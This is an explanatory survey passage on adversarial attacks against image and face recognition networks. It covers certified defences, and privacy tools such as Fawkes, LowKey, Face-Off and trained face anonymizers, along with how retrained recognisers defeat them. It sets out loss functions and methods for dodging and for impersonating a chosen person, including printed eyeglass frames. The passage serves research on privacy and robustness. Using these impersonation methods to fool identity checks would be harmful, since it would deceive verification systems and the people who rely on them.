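Adversarial training makes a network ignore many changes that people also ignore, so we might expect it to make the network's categories more like ours. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this in November with four robust ImageNet networks. They searched an image generator's output for pictures that two of the networks confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures, and each picture was judged ten times.

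On pictures made to have two networks disagree, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. An average of about 50% is expected for the networks, because a person can agree with only one of the two networks on each picture. The stronger evidence against them is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. In a simulation, a network whose judgements matched people's would have scored at least 85.5%, even on pictures aimed at it.

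A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree measurably more with people. The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to help. In earlier work on simpler images, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one gave different answers.

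Reznik and colleagues point out that the training goal covers only small changes to real photographs. It does not directly specify which images should count as a lion when they differ more from those photographs, and the pictures the team generated were not limited to small changes.

### A defence with a proof

All the robust accuracies above could fall if someone finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing this 2019 method. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel.

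If the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof works for any network because it relies only on the noise. Altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a small move the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. The worst network has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Moving a distance r towards it lowers the leading label's share from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. In the example, a move of 0.1 lowers the share from 90% to 81%, and a move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the labels tie.

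The guarantee has several limits:

- **It covers small changes.** An L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about 1.5 brightness levels per value. Over a 224-by-224 colour photograph it is about a fifth of a level.
- **More noise costs accuracy.** Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but the network has to recognise noisier pictures. At σ = 0.25 the noise is already about 64 brightness levels.
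- **The probabilities are estimates.** Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.62. With 100,000 copies the limit is 0.95, at a hundred times the computation.
- **The label may be wrong.** The proof shows that a small change can't alter the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

Other methods can prove resistance within an L∞ budget, but they greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network that is provably resistant at 8/255 on 32.24% of test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images it still classifies correctly under attack. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

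### Changes outside the budget

Training a network to resist one kind of change partly protects it against others. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-weight network only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. It kept 70.4% accuracy against L2 changes of length 2, about 14 points better than earlier networks trained for L∞. An attacker with that L2 budget can turn four values from 0 to 1, which the training budget did not allow. Accuracy was much lower, at 46.7%, against L1 changes totalling 75, which could turn 75 values from 0 to 1.

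Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes not designed to mislead it. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of image corruptions they use.

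One possible remedy is to train the network on new kinds of attack as they appear. Talluri describes a way to do this that preserves more of the network's resistance to earlier attacks, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to kinds of attack that weren't included in training.

Robust accuracy against small changes is only an upper limit on accuracy against larger changes of the same kind. A network with at most 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed that figure at 16/255, because the larger budget includes every change in the smaller one, but it could do far worse. Someone altering a portrait can exceed the budget that a recogniser's operator trained for, provided the result still looks acceptable.

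## How is the attack changed to fool a face recogniser?

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, while a face recogniser usually compares two photographs and reports whether they show the same person. The budgets and gradient steps described so far still apply, but the attack needs a different loss.

### From photograph to match

Most recognisers process a photograph in the same order:

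1. A detector finds the face.
2. The software locates five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
3. It rotates, scales and shifts the picture to bring the landmarks as close as possible to standard positions, then crops it, often to 112 by 112 pixels.
4. A network turns the crop into an embedding, typically of 128 or 512 numbers.
5. The software compares this embedding with a stored one and reports a match if the two are similar enough.

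The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For photographs x and r it is

s(x, r) = f(x) · f(r) / (‖f(x)‖₂ ‖f(r)‖₂),

where f(x) is the embedding of x. Suppose a system reports a match at 0.3 or above. Two photographs of a woman have embeddings 40 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.77 and they match. If she alters one of them so that the angle grows to 75 degrees, the similarity falls to 0.26 and they no longer match. The boundary is at about 72.5 degrees.

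Each network needs its own threshold. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) calculated the thresholds at which four common recognisers would wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people. For aligned faces, the thresholds ranged from 0.179 to 0.467, which correspond to angles of about 80 and 62 degrees. Lowering the similarity to 0.3 would therefore be enough to fool the network with the highest threshold but not the one with the lowest.

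A phone that unlocks by face does verification, which means comparing the user's face with one stored face. A face search engine does identification, which means comparing a new photo with a whole database. A 1% error rate would be too high for identification, because a million strangers would produce 10,000 false matches. Face search engines rank the stored photos by similarity and return the closest. A person stays hidden if enough strangers' photos rank above their own, which should be easier in a larger database.

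### A loss for people who are not on the list

Cross-entropy requires a probability for the correct label, and the Carlini-Wagner attack requires its logit. Developers often train a recogniser to label thousands of known people, then discard the last layer and keep the embedding. The finished system has to compare people who were not in its training data, so it has no logit for them. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022) credits Zhong and Deng with adapting the iterative form of FGSM by computing the loss on embeddings instead of labels.

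Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, give objectives for both kinds of attack. They use the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, which equals 2 − 2s, so the objectives can also be written with cosine similarity:

dodging: minimise s(x + δ, r)

impersonation: maximise s(x + δ, t)

Here r is a second photo of the same person, and t is a photo of the person the attacker wants to be mistaken for. Dodging succeeds when the altered photo's similarity to r falls below the threshold τ, and impersonation succeeds when its similarity to t reaches τ. In both cases the perturbation δ must stay within the budget.

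The three attacks then need few changes. For dodging they become

FGSM: x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇s(x, r)))

PGD: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇s(xₜ, r)))

Carlini-Wagner: minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(s(x + δ, r) − τ, 0).

For impersonation, t replaces r, the minus signs in the first two lines become plus signs, and the penalty in the third becomes max(τ − s(x + δ, t), 0). For anonymization with τ = 0.3, a similarity of 0.77 adds 0.47c to the Carlini-Wagner sum, while 0.26 adds nothing, so the search stops at the surrogate's threshold. Setting τ to 0.1 instead allows a margin for an unknown recogniser.

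The choice of r matters at the first step. The gradient of an image's similarity to itself is zero, so with r = x, FGSM would return the photo unchanged and PGD would need its random start. Using another photo of the same person as r solves this problem for both attacks. It also makes the similarity fall much faster as the angle widens. Going from 40 to 41 degrees lowers the similarity by 0.011, about 75 times the drop of 0.00015 from 0 to 1 degree.

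Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool a recogniser whose weights the attacker had. The table gives the median L2 size of that change for two well-known recognisers, in brightness levels per pixel value.

| Attack | ArcFace, dodging | ArcFace, impersonation | FaceNet, dodging | FaceNet, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
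| Carlini-Wagner | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of Yang and colleagues' 15 recognisers, although they describe it as the harder task. The likely reason is the similarity threshold. If it is 0.3, two photos of one person might start at 0.77 and have to fall by 0.47, whereas two strangers with perpendicular embeddings start at 0 and have to rise by only 0.3. In verification, an impersonator only has to reach the threshold, and doesn't have to resemble the target more than anyone else does.

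Impersonation also doesn't guarantee privacy. If two people's embeddings are 90 degrees apart, an altered photo whose embedding is halfway between them is 45 degrees from each. Its cosine similarity to both is 0.71, so it matches both. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) therefore treats dodging as a separate goal, and reports a method that makes dodging more successful without weakening impersonation.

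An attack made for one face recogniser may not transfer well to another, because recognisers differ in which parts of the face they rely on most. Yang and colleagues modified MI-FGSM to cover four small squares of the face image, centred on randomly chosen landmarks, before computing each gradient. This kept the perturbation from depending too heavily on one region, such as the eyes, and helped it transfer better to other recognisers.

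They also tested recognisers with adversarial training. The iterative attack had to change pixel values by up to about 10 levels to dodge the recogniser with the standard form of this training, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 levels for the 15 ordinary networks. But that recogniser judged only 91.3% of unaltered pairs correctly, while the ordinary networks judged at least 98.2% correctly.

### Printed eyeglass frames

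A person walking past a camera can't edit its image, but can wear something that changes it. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool two recognisers, and attacked a third only with digitally altered images. All three were classifiers that matched each face to someone on a fixed list of people (10 and 143 for the first two, 2,622 for the third), so the attack could still use the ordinary loss on labels.

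With full control of the digital image, the researchers could change the whole face and succeed every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Such a faint pattern would not survive printing, because printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They therefore restricted the change to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let it be as strong as necessary.

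To impersonate a person l, they looked for one pattern δ that worked on a whole set of photos of the wearer:

minimise the sum over the photos of loss(x + δ, l) + 0.15 · TV(δ) + 0.25 · NPS(δ).

For dodging, the first term is the negative of the loss for the wearer's own label. The other two terms make the pattern easier to print and photograph:

- Total variation, TV, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For each pixel, it takes the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, and adds up √(difference₁² + difference₂²). A flat area contributes 0, while a pixel that differs by 0.3 from both neighbours contributes 0.42. Keeping TV low gives smooth patches of colour, which cameras capture more accurately.
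- The non-printability score, NPS, multiplies together a pixel's distances from each of 30 colours that the printer can produce, then adds up the results for all pixels. Because it is a product, being close to any one printable colour is enough to make it small.

At each step, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the face. A run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing one pair cost about $0.22.

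Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The table gives the share of photos in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, an impersonation counts as a success only if the recogniser's probability for the target exceeded 0.85 for the list of 10 people or 0.90 for the list of 143.

| People on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
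|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C, larger frames | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller recogniser at all with the standard frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because the recogniser associated glasses with C, the only person wearing them in its training photos. Frames covering 10% of the image worked but were more conspicuous.

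The impersonation results are more convincing than the dodging results. The comparison photos showed the wearers without glasses, so the dodging test doesn't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of large, bright glasses. On Face++, a commercial service, digitally added glasses in random colours were enough for dodging in several images. But random glasses would be unlikely to make the recogniser name one particular celebrity in every photo.

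The frames became a standard physical test. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for evaluating face recognisers, uses them alongside PGD, its representative digital attack. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) extends the idea of adding requirements such as printability to the attacker's objective.

### Which photograph should change?

The frames alter the probe, the new photo that someone wants to identify. Most people have little control over such photos, which may come from street cameras or strangers' phones. They have more control over the photos they post, which a company may collect for its gallery, the stored set of reference pictures.

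Cosine similarity is the same in either direction, so moving the stored embedding 75 degrees away works as well as moving the new one. But a stored photo needs protection from every future picture of the person, and one unaltered copy in the gallery may be enough for a match. Altering both photos can backfire if someone moves them towards the same stranger's face, because the altered photos then end up close to each other and match.

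Many face recognisers keep their network fixed and only save a new embedding for each person. Others train a classifier on the stored photos, so altered photos can cause it to learn someone's appearance incorrectly. Changing a model through its training data is called data poisoning.

### Fawkes: altering what a recogniser learns

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) targets recognisers that train on a person's posted photos. It alters, or "cloaks", those photos before the user posts them. A recogniser trained on the cloaked photos should then give somebody else's name to unaltered photos of the user.

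Fawkes first chooses another person whose embeddings are very different from the user's. For each of the user's photos x, it picks a photo t of that person and solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖₂ subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ 0.007.

DSSIM measures how much the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas have changed, which is closer to what people notice than an Lp distance is. The program turns the limit into a penalty, keeps pixels valid with the tanh variables from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and runs Adam for 1,000 steps. Aiming at another person's photo also gives the search a useful gradient from the start.

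The other person doesn't have to be on the recogniser's list. Suppose cloaking moves Alice's training photos 75 degrees from her real face. If someone else on the list is 70 degrees from her real face, the recogniser gives her new photos that person's name. If everyone else is at least 80 degrees away, it still labels the photos "Alice". This fits a test by Shan and colleagues, in which protection rose from 68% with two people on the list to over 99% with more than six.

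Cloaks made on an ordinary surrogate transferred poorly, so the researchers trained their surrogates adversarially. Cloaks made on these surrogates caused the recogniser to misidentify at least 95% of a user's new photos, even when it used a different network than the surrogate. The researchers also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one of their team to each of three commercial services, then tested each service with 32 unaltered photos. The table shows how many of the 32 each service failed to identify.

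| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary surrogate | Cloak from a robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The result for Rekognition is surprising because the service compares similarity scores and doesn't train on the uploaded photos. But the test used one person and 50 stored photos, which is small for services that search large databases.

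Fawkes depends on the user cloaking nearly all of their photos. When more than 15% of a user's training photos were unaltered, protection fell below 39%. The proposed remedy is a second account under another name, containing pictures altered so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's real face. The recogniser can then label new photos of the user with that other name. In a test that assumed the user knew the recogniser's network, this kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's original photos had leaked.

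### LowKey: altering what a recogniser stores

Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that leading recognisers use large pretrained networks and don't train on each person's photos. Their system moves a stored photo's embedding away from the original, without aiming at another person. For one surrogate f, the objective is

maximise ½ · [D(x′) + D(G(x′))] − 0.05 · LPIPS(x, x′),

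where D(z) = ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(z))‖² / ‖f(A(x))‖. The function A detects, aligns and crops the face, so the gradient takes the resizing into account. G blurs the image slightly. LPIPS measures visible change by comparing the two images inside a network trained on ImageNet. It acts as a penalty, not a fixed limit, so some pictures change much more than others.

The blurred copy gives the search a direction at the start, when x′ = x and the slope of D(x′) is zero, because its embedding already differs slightly from the original photo's. Using it also makes the perturbation harder to remove by blurring. When the researchers blurred protected photos before recognition, the correct person was among the 50 closest matches in 3% to 10% of trials if the attack had used G, and in 65% to 79% if it had not.

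LowKey takes 50 signed gradient steps using four surrogates at once, one for each pairing of two network designs with two training losses, ArcFace and CosFace. In the main test, Cherepanova and colleagues altered every stored photo of 100 people and put these photos in a gallery with photos of the other people in the dataset. For Rekognition, the gallery included a million photos of strangers. They also tested full-size photos of ten people. The table shows how often each service still found the right person.

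| Service and measure | Main test, unaltered | Main test, LowKey | Full-size, unaltered | Full-size, strongest LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, closest match | 93.7% | 0.6% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Rekognition, 50 closest | 95.4% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 32.5% |
| Azure, closest match | 90.5% | 0.1% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 closest matches matter because police, for example, may want a list of suspects. By that measure, LowKey failed to protect 32.5% of the full-size test photos on Rekognition when it stored about seventeen photos of each person, and 11% when it stored five.

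The protection visibly changes the photo, mostly the skin texture. Raising the LPIPS penalty from 0.05 to 0.08 made the changes less obvious, but it also raised the share of trials in the main test where Rekognition placed the right person among its 50 closest matches from 2.4% to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that nobody can fool the best recognisers without a visible change. They reported that Fawkes gave little protection in the same tests. Later researchers have retested both systems.

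### Face-Off: altering the query

*Face-Off* alters a photo before the user uploads it to a social network, to stop the network from tagging the face. The change takes effect when the recogniser compares the altered photo with those it already has, so the recogniser doesn't need to have trained on it.

The system uses several other photos of the user, a₁ to aₖ, and increases the average distance from all of them:

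maximise (‖f(x + δ) − f(a₁)‖₂ + … + ‖f(x + δ) − f(aₖ)‖₂) / k subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Its designers found that this worked better than moving away from the average of the user's embeddings. A targeted version also pulls the photo towards another person. With one of its losses, the attack keeps altering the photo until it is closer to that person than to the user by a margin κ, much as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can use these losses, and choosing one attack over the other made little difference to transfer.

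The surrogates are versions of two recognisers, FaceNet and CenterNet. To improve transfer, the program multiplies the finished perturbation by a factor α. With α = 2, a change of 3 brightness levels becomes 6. This helped transfer more than raising κ did, and it takes almost no computation, whereas raising κ makes the search longer. Users can choose α themselves, and there is no fixed limit on how visible the multiplied perturbation can be.

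In August 2018, the designers altered photos of Matt Damon to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio and had three commercial services compare them with the originals. The similarity score fell below the matching threshold once the alteration reached an L2 size of about 4.5 on Rekognition, 6 on Azure and 12 on Face++. The same altered photos still worked to varying degrees two years later.

In a broader test with six celebrities, they checked whether the correct name was among a service's top three. These are the results with κ = 10:

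| Service | α = 1.8 | α = 5.0 | α = 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 96% | 46% | 24% |
| Azure | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Rekognition | 95% | 45% | 35% |

Good protection therefore needed strong amplification. When the designers showed people portraits with α between 1.4 and 2.4, only 40% were willing to upload any of them. People were much more willing when the face was a small part of the picture. The portraits were made with a different surrogate, so their α values aren't strictly comparable, but their protection may well have been weak.

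## What does a trained face modifier do that a computed perturbation does not?

Fawkes, LowKey and Face-Off search for a new perturbation for every photo, and the person's friends should still recognise the result. A face modifier is a neural network that redraws any face in a single pass, and its designers can train it to hide the person from people as well as from software. *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection* (Ren, Lee and Ryoo, 2018) describes one designed with home cameras in mind. A parent might want an alert when a child drinks something dirty, without a recording of the child's face that a hacker could steal.

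Ren et al. cite FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack as related work because their modifier also has to fool a face classifier. But they want the change to be large and visible, and the action in the video has to stay recognisable.

### Three networks trained together

The system consists of three networks:

- The modifier, M, takes a face and returns a redrawn one.
- The face classifier, D, names the person. It starts as SphereFace, a recogniser already trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of photos of 10,575 people.
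- The action detector, A, marks where in a video frame someone is doing something and names the action.

Training uses labelled face photos and, separately, videos with labelled actions, so nobody has to identify the people in the videos. In each video frame, M redraws every detected face before A processes the frame. Write x for a face photo, y for the person in it and v′ for a frame with redrawn faces. Training adjusts M and A to

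minimise action loss(v′) − identity loss(M(x), y) + λ · ‖M(x) − x‖₁,

and adjusts D to

minimise identity loss(M(x), y) + identity loss(x, y).

The minus sign rewards M when D gets the name wrong. The last term in the first line adds up the changes to all the pixels, which helps preserve pose and brightness. Its weight λ is small, so M can still change a face a great deal. The second term for D keeps it accurate on ordinary faces.

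The updates alternate:

1. M redraws a batch of face photos, and D learns to name the people in both the redrawn and the original versions.
2. M redraws the faces in some video frames.
3. M and A change their weights while D stays fixed.
4. The cycle repeats with new photos and frames.

At the end, the researchers froze M and D and trained A a little longer, because its input had kept changing until then.

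FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack work against a classifier with fixed weights, while a face modifier is trained against a classifier that keeps learning from the altered faces. Adversarial training similarly alternates between altering images and updating a classifier, but its goal is to produce the classifier, and it uses the altered images only as training data.

A generator can be trained against a face recogniser that doesn't adapt. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* trains a network to design eyeglass frames that look like real ones and fool a face recogniser. Its frames succeeded at impersonation about 70% of the time on average, compared with 31% for earlier ones. The recogniser's weights never change, so the generator only has to find weaknesses in that one network.

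A classifier that trains on the modified faces is harder to fool than a fixed one. Suppose a face were a single number, +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. A modifier that reverses the sign would fool a fixed classifier every time, but a classifier trained on the modified faces would learn to reverse its rule and always be right. Only a modifier that returns the same number for both people would prevent the classifier from learning to tell them apart.

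### What the modifier hides and what it keeps

The main test used DALY, a set of videos of ten everyday actions. The scores below are average precision, which measures both how many of the actions the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The maximum is 100. The first column gives the mean over all ten actions (mAP). For the blurred versions, the researchers shrank each face to the stated size and enlarged it again.

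| Treatment of the face | All actions | Drinking | Brushing teeth | Playing harmonica | Cleaning floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.85 | 31.23 | 51.26 | 73.91 | 76.73 |
| Trained modifier | 52.32 | 22.93 | 33.08 | 55.32 | 77.12 |
| Blur, 24 by 24 pixels | 51.97 | 15.23 | 39.84 | 51.78 | 79.93 |
| Blur, 8 by 8 pixels | 42.39 | 6.60 | 17.87 | 31.13 | 79.39 |
| Black mask | 38.86 | 6.59 | 15.19 | 21.32 | 78.86 |

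Action detection scores fell by 4.5 points overall with the modifier and by 18 with masking. The differences come from actions near the face, and hiding the face didn't hurt the detection of floor cleaning at all. The mildest blur preserved action detection almost as well as the modifier overall, and better for brushing teeth, but it hid identity less well from the face classifier. Only masking and the strongest blur hid identity better than the modifier.

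Ren and his co-authors measured how well the modifier hid identity by having the trained classifier judge whether pairs of photos showed the same person. It was right 94.75% of the time on original faces and 66.95% of the time on modified ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ten people also judged whether two modified faces came from the same person. They were right 53.3% of the time, close to chance. Recognition of celebrities from the modified pictures was low, but participants could still name 19.75% of those they knew.

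The modifier tended to give different photos of one person the same new face. This surprised Ren and colleagues, since the losses don't require it. They suspect that mapping each person to a new identity is easier to learn than disguising each photo separately. The consistency is a weakness for privacy because the new face works like a pseudonym. Someone who can't name the person may still be able to tell that two videos show the same person.

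### Why random targets gave a blur

Ren and his co-authors also tried training the modifier to make the classifier return a randomly chosen name. Attacks on single images often use a random target like this, but here the modifier blurred everyone's face in a similar way.

A targeted attack on one photo keeps the same target throughout the search. With random targets, the modifier might have to turn a photo into person 17 in one training step and into person 4,203 in another. It returns the same output for the same photo, so it can't do both. Ren and his co-authors think the constantly changing goal caused mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same output whatever the input.

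Their final method uses gradient ascent on the loss for the correct name. The goal is then always to move away from the real person, and any other plausible face will do, so the output still looks like a face.

Replacing every face with the same blur would be ideal for anonymity, since no recogniser could learn anything from it, but it would also remove the detail that the action detector needs.

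### Would a new recogniser fail too?

The 66.95% is the accuracy of the classifier that was trained alongside the modifier. Someone who obtains the modifier could run it on thousands of labelled photos and train a new recogniser on the results, but Ren and his co-authors don't report such a test. They did notice that the modifier tended to outperform the classifier during training. The 94.75% shows that the classifier still worked, but it could be less accurate on modified faces than a recogniser trained from scratch.

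Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran the missing test on a similar system in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. Their network alters whole video frames so that software can recognise eight actions but not which of 13 pairs of actors is performing them. They point out that one recogniser is enough to show that the actions are still recognisable, but privacy requires every possible recogniser to fail. After training, they therefore froze the anonymizer, trained ten new networks to identify the actors from its output, and judged privacy by the most accurate one.

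They also tried two ways of making the opponent harder to beat during training. In the first, they restarted it with random weights every 100 steps and trained it until it was strong again. In the second, they used several opponents and trained the anonymizer against whichever was most confident. The table shows how often the best new network identified the right pair of actors.

| Opponents in training | Without restarts | With restarts | Action accuracy, with restarts |
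|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 60.5% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 47.7% | 82.2% |
| 16 | 67.3% | 42.5% | 82.6% |
| 18 | 64.2% | 50.6% | 82.3% |

On unaltered video, a network named the right pair 98.87% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The anonymizer removed information, but even with its best version, a new network was right more than 40% of the time. The paper's text reports 41.8% for 18 opponents with restarts, but one of the ten networks in its results reached 50.6%, and the paper's stated rule is to count the highest result.

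The result also depends on the choice of test network. With one opponent and no restarts, the ten new networks scored between 60.6% and 73.6%, so a researcher who tested only one might have reported a figure 13 points too low.

Wu and colleagues also trained the anonymizer to maximise the entropy of the opponent's answer, a measure of uncertainty, instead of the loss for the correct name. They did this because raising the loss made training unstable, but the toy case suggests a further advantage. If the classifier gives Alice's photo a 50% chance of being Alice, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69. If it gives 1%, the loss rises to 4.6 but the entropy falls to 0.06. Raising the loss therefore rewards reversing the sign, which a new classifier can learn to undo, while maximising entropy rewards erasing the difference.

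Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared this goal with two other training methods in a follow-up, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, and found that it worked best. Forty volunteers also looked for signs of gender, skin colour, nudity and relationships, and for visible faces, in anonymized videos. They could recognise the actions but none of the private attributes. Newly trained networks, tested on the full collection from which those videos came, lost only about 8% of their score for detecting such attributes, so fooling people is evidently poor evidence that a retrained network would fail.

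These figures don't apply directly to Ren's modifier, which changes only faces. The networks in Wu's tests could also use clothing and body shape, and cropping out the faces gave almost no protection. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found the same in a test of six networks that match people across images. Anonymizing the faces lowered their average score only from 58.07 to 56.68, and retraining raised it to 57.44. So a face modifier alone can't make someone anonymous in video if the rest of the body is visible.

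### Retraining against newer tools

Later tests with retrained recognisers raise similar concerns. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied four tools meant to hide a face from software while leaving it recognisable to friends. They ran each tool on 2,048 photos of 1,024 people and trained a copy of an ordinary recogniser to give each protected photo the same embedding as its original. An extra loss term preserved the recogniser's performance on unprotected faces. They then searched a gallery of 107,676 photos for 192 people who were not in the training photos. The table shows how often the closest match was the right person.

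| Tool | Ordinary recogniser, one photo protected | Retrained recogniser, one photo protected | Ordinary recogniser, both photos protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% |

TIP-IM and Protego add perturbations, PerceptFace generates a slightly different face, and WDP uses a diffusion model. Diffusion models create images by removing noise step by step. The last column shows the pseudonym problem. PerceptFace hides the link between a protected photo and an ordinary photo of the same person, but two protected photos of that person match 91.7% of the time without retraining.

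Guo and colleagues argue that such tools can't avoid the weakness, because a network can also use whatever lets friends recognise the face. The argument doesn't apply to a modifier that is meant to fool people as well as networks, and they didn't test one.

An opponent can also try to undo the anonymization before running recognition. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) trained a network on pairs of original and anonymized faces to restore the originals. They found that 11 of 15 anonymization methods were at least partly reversible.

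Even so, tests with fixed recognisers remain common. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common benchmark in October after finding more than 60 datasets and 20 measures in the literature. The benchmark averages privacy scores over three pretrained recognisers, which makes it harder to score well by fooling only one, but none of the three is trained on the anonymized faces.

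### What later generators change

Semi-adversarial networks alter a portrait so that software misclassifies the person's gender while a face recogniser still matches the portrait to the right person. Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, mention a later version that hides several attributes. Such a network might suit a company that needs to verify its customers but has no reason to profile them.

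Makeup transfer changes only the makeup on a face. AMT-GAN and DiffAM copy makeup from a reference photo onto the user's face and adjust it so that recognisers match the face to a chosen other person. DiffAM uses a diffusion model, and AMT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Friends should still recognise the user, so the argument about retraining probably applies here too. The survey *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) also requires that an anonymized face match nobody else, to avoid blaming a stranger, and makeup transfer deliberately breaks this rule.

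Other methods replace the whole face. Celona and his co-authors generate a new head region, guided by 68 landmarks, and then restore the original lighting and skin tone. *Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025) uses a diffusion model that separates identity from the rest of the face, while *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) can also recover the original. Replacement should leave less identifying information for a retrained recogniser than a perturbation does, though any preserved detail, such as the position of the landmarks, could still reveal some.

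*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion method with "privacy" in its title, generates a face that looks like someone else to people but that recognisers still match to the original person. That would be useful for logging in to a bank, but it would not hide the person from a face search engine.

Adversarial examples can also work against the anonymizer itself. Many replacement systems use a recogniser to measure the identity they have to remove. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) describes an attack on one such system, FIVA, that altered the photos before FIVA processed them. Perturbations computed on CosFace, a different recogniser from the one inside FIVA, transferred well enough to make FIVA leak identity, while those computed on FaceNet had less effect.

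## How well do altered photographs protect people in practice?

A photograph altered today may have to fool recognisers that don't exist yet, because a company that has copied it can upgrade its software at any time. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects people who use Fawkes and LowKey to alter the photos they post so that a recogniser can't identify them in later, unaltered photos.

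The tests used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity stood in for the user. The researchers altered all of that person's stored photos with a tool at its strongest setting and left everyone else's unaltered. The recogniser then labelled each new, unaltered photo of the user with the name on the stored photo that had the nearest embedding. The tool's protection rate is the share of new photos that got the wrong name, averaged over 20 users.

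Both tools worked against WebFace, an ordinary recogniser. It misidentified the tools' users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who used neither tool.

### Training on the tool's own output

Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, including the operator of a recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran both tools on photos of half the celebrities, then trained WebFace for another 500 steps on the original and altered versions, labelling both with the same name. Afterwards the recogniser misidentified users of either tool no more often than anyone else, even though that training had not included the test users' photos.

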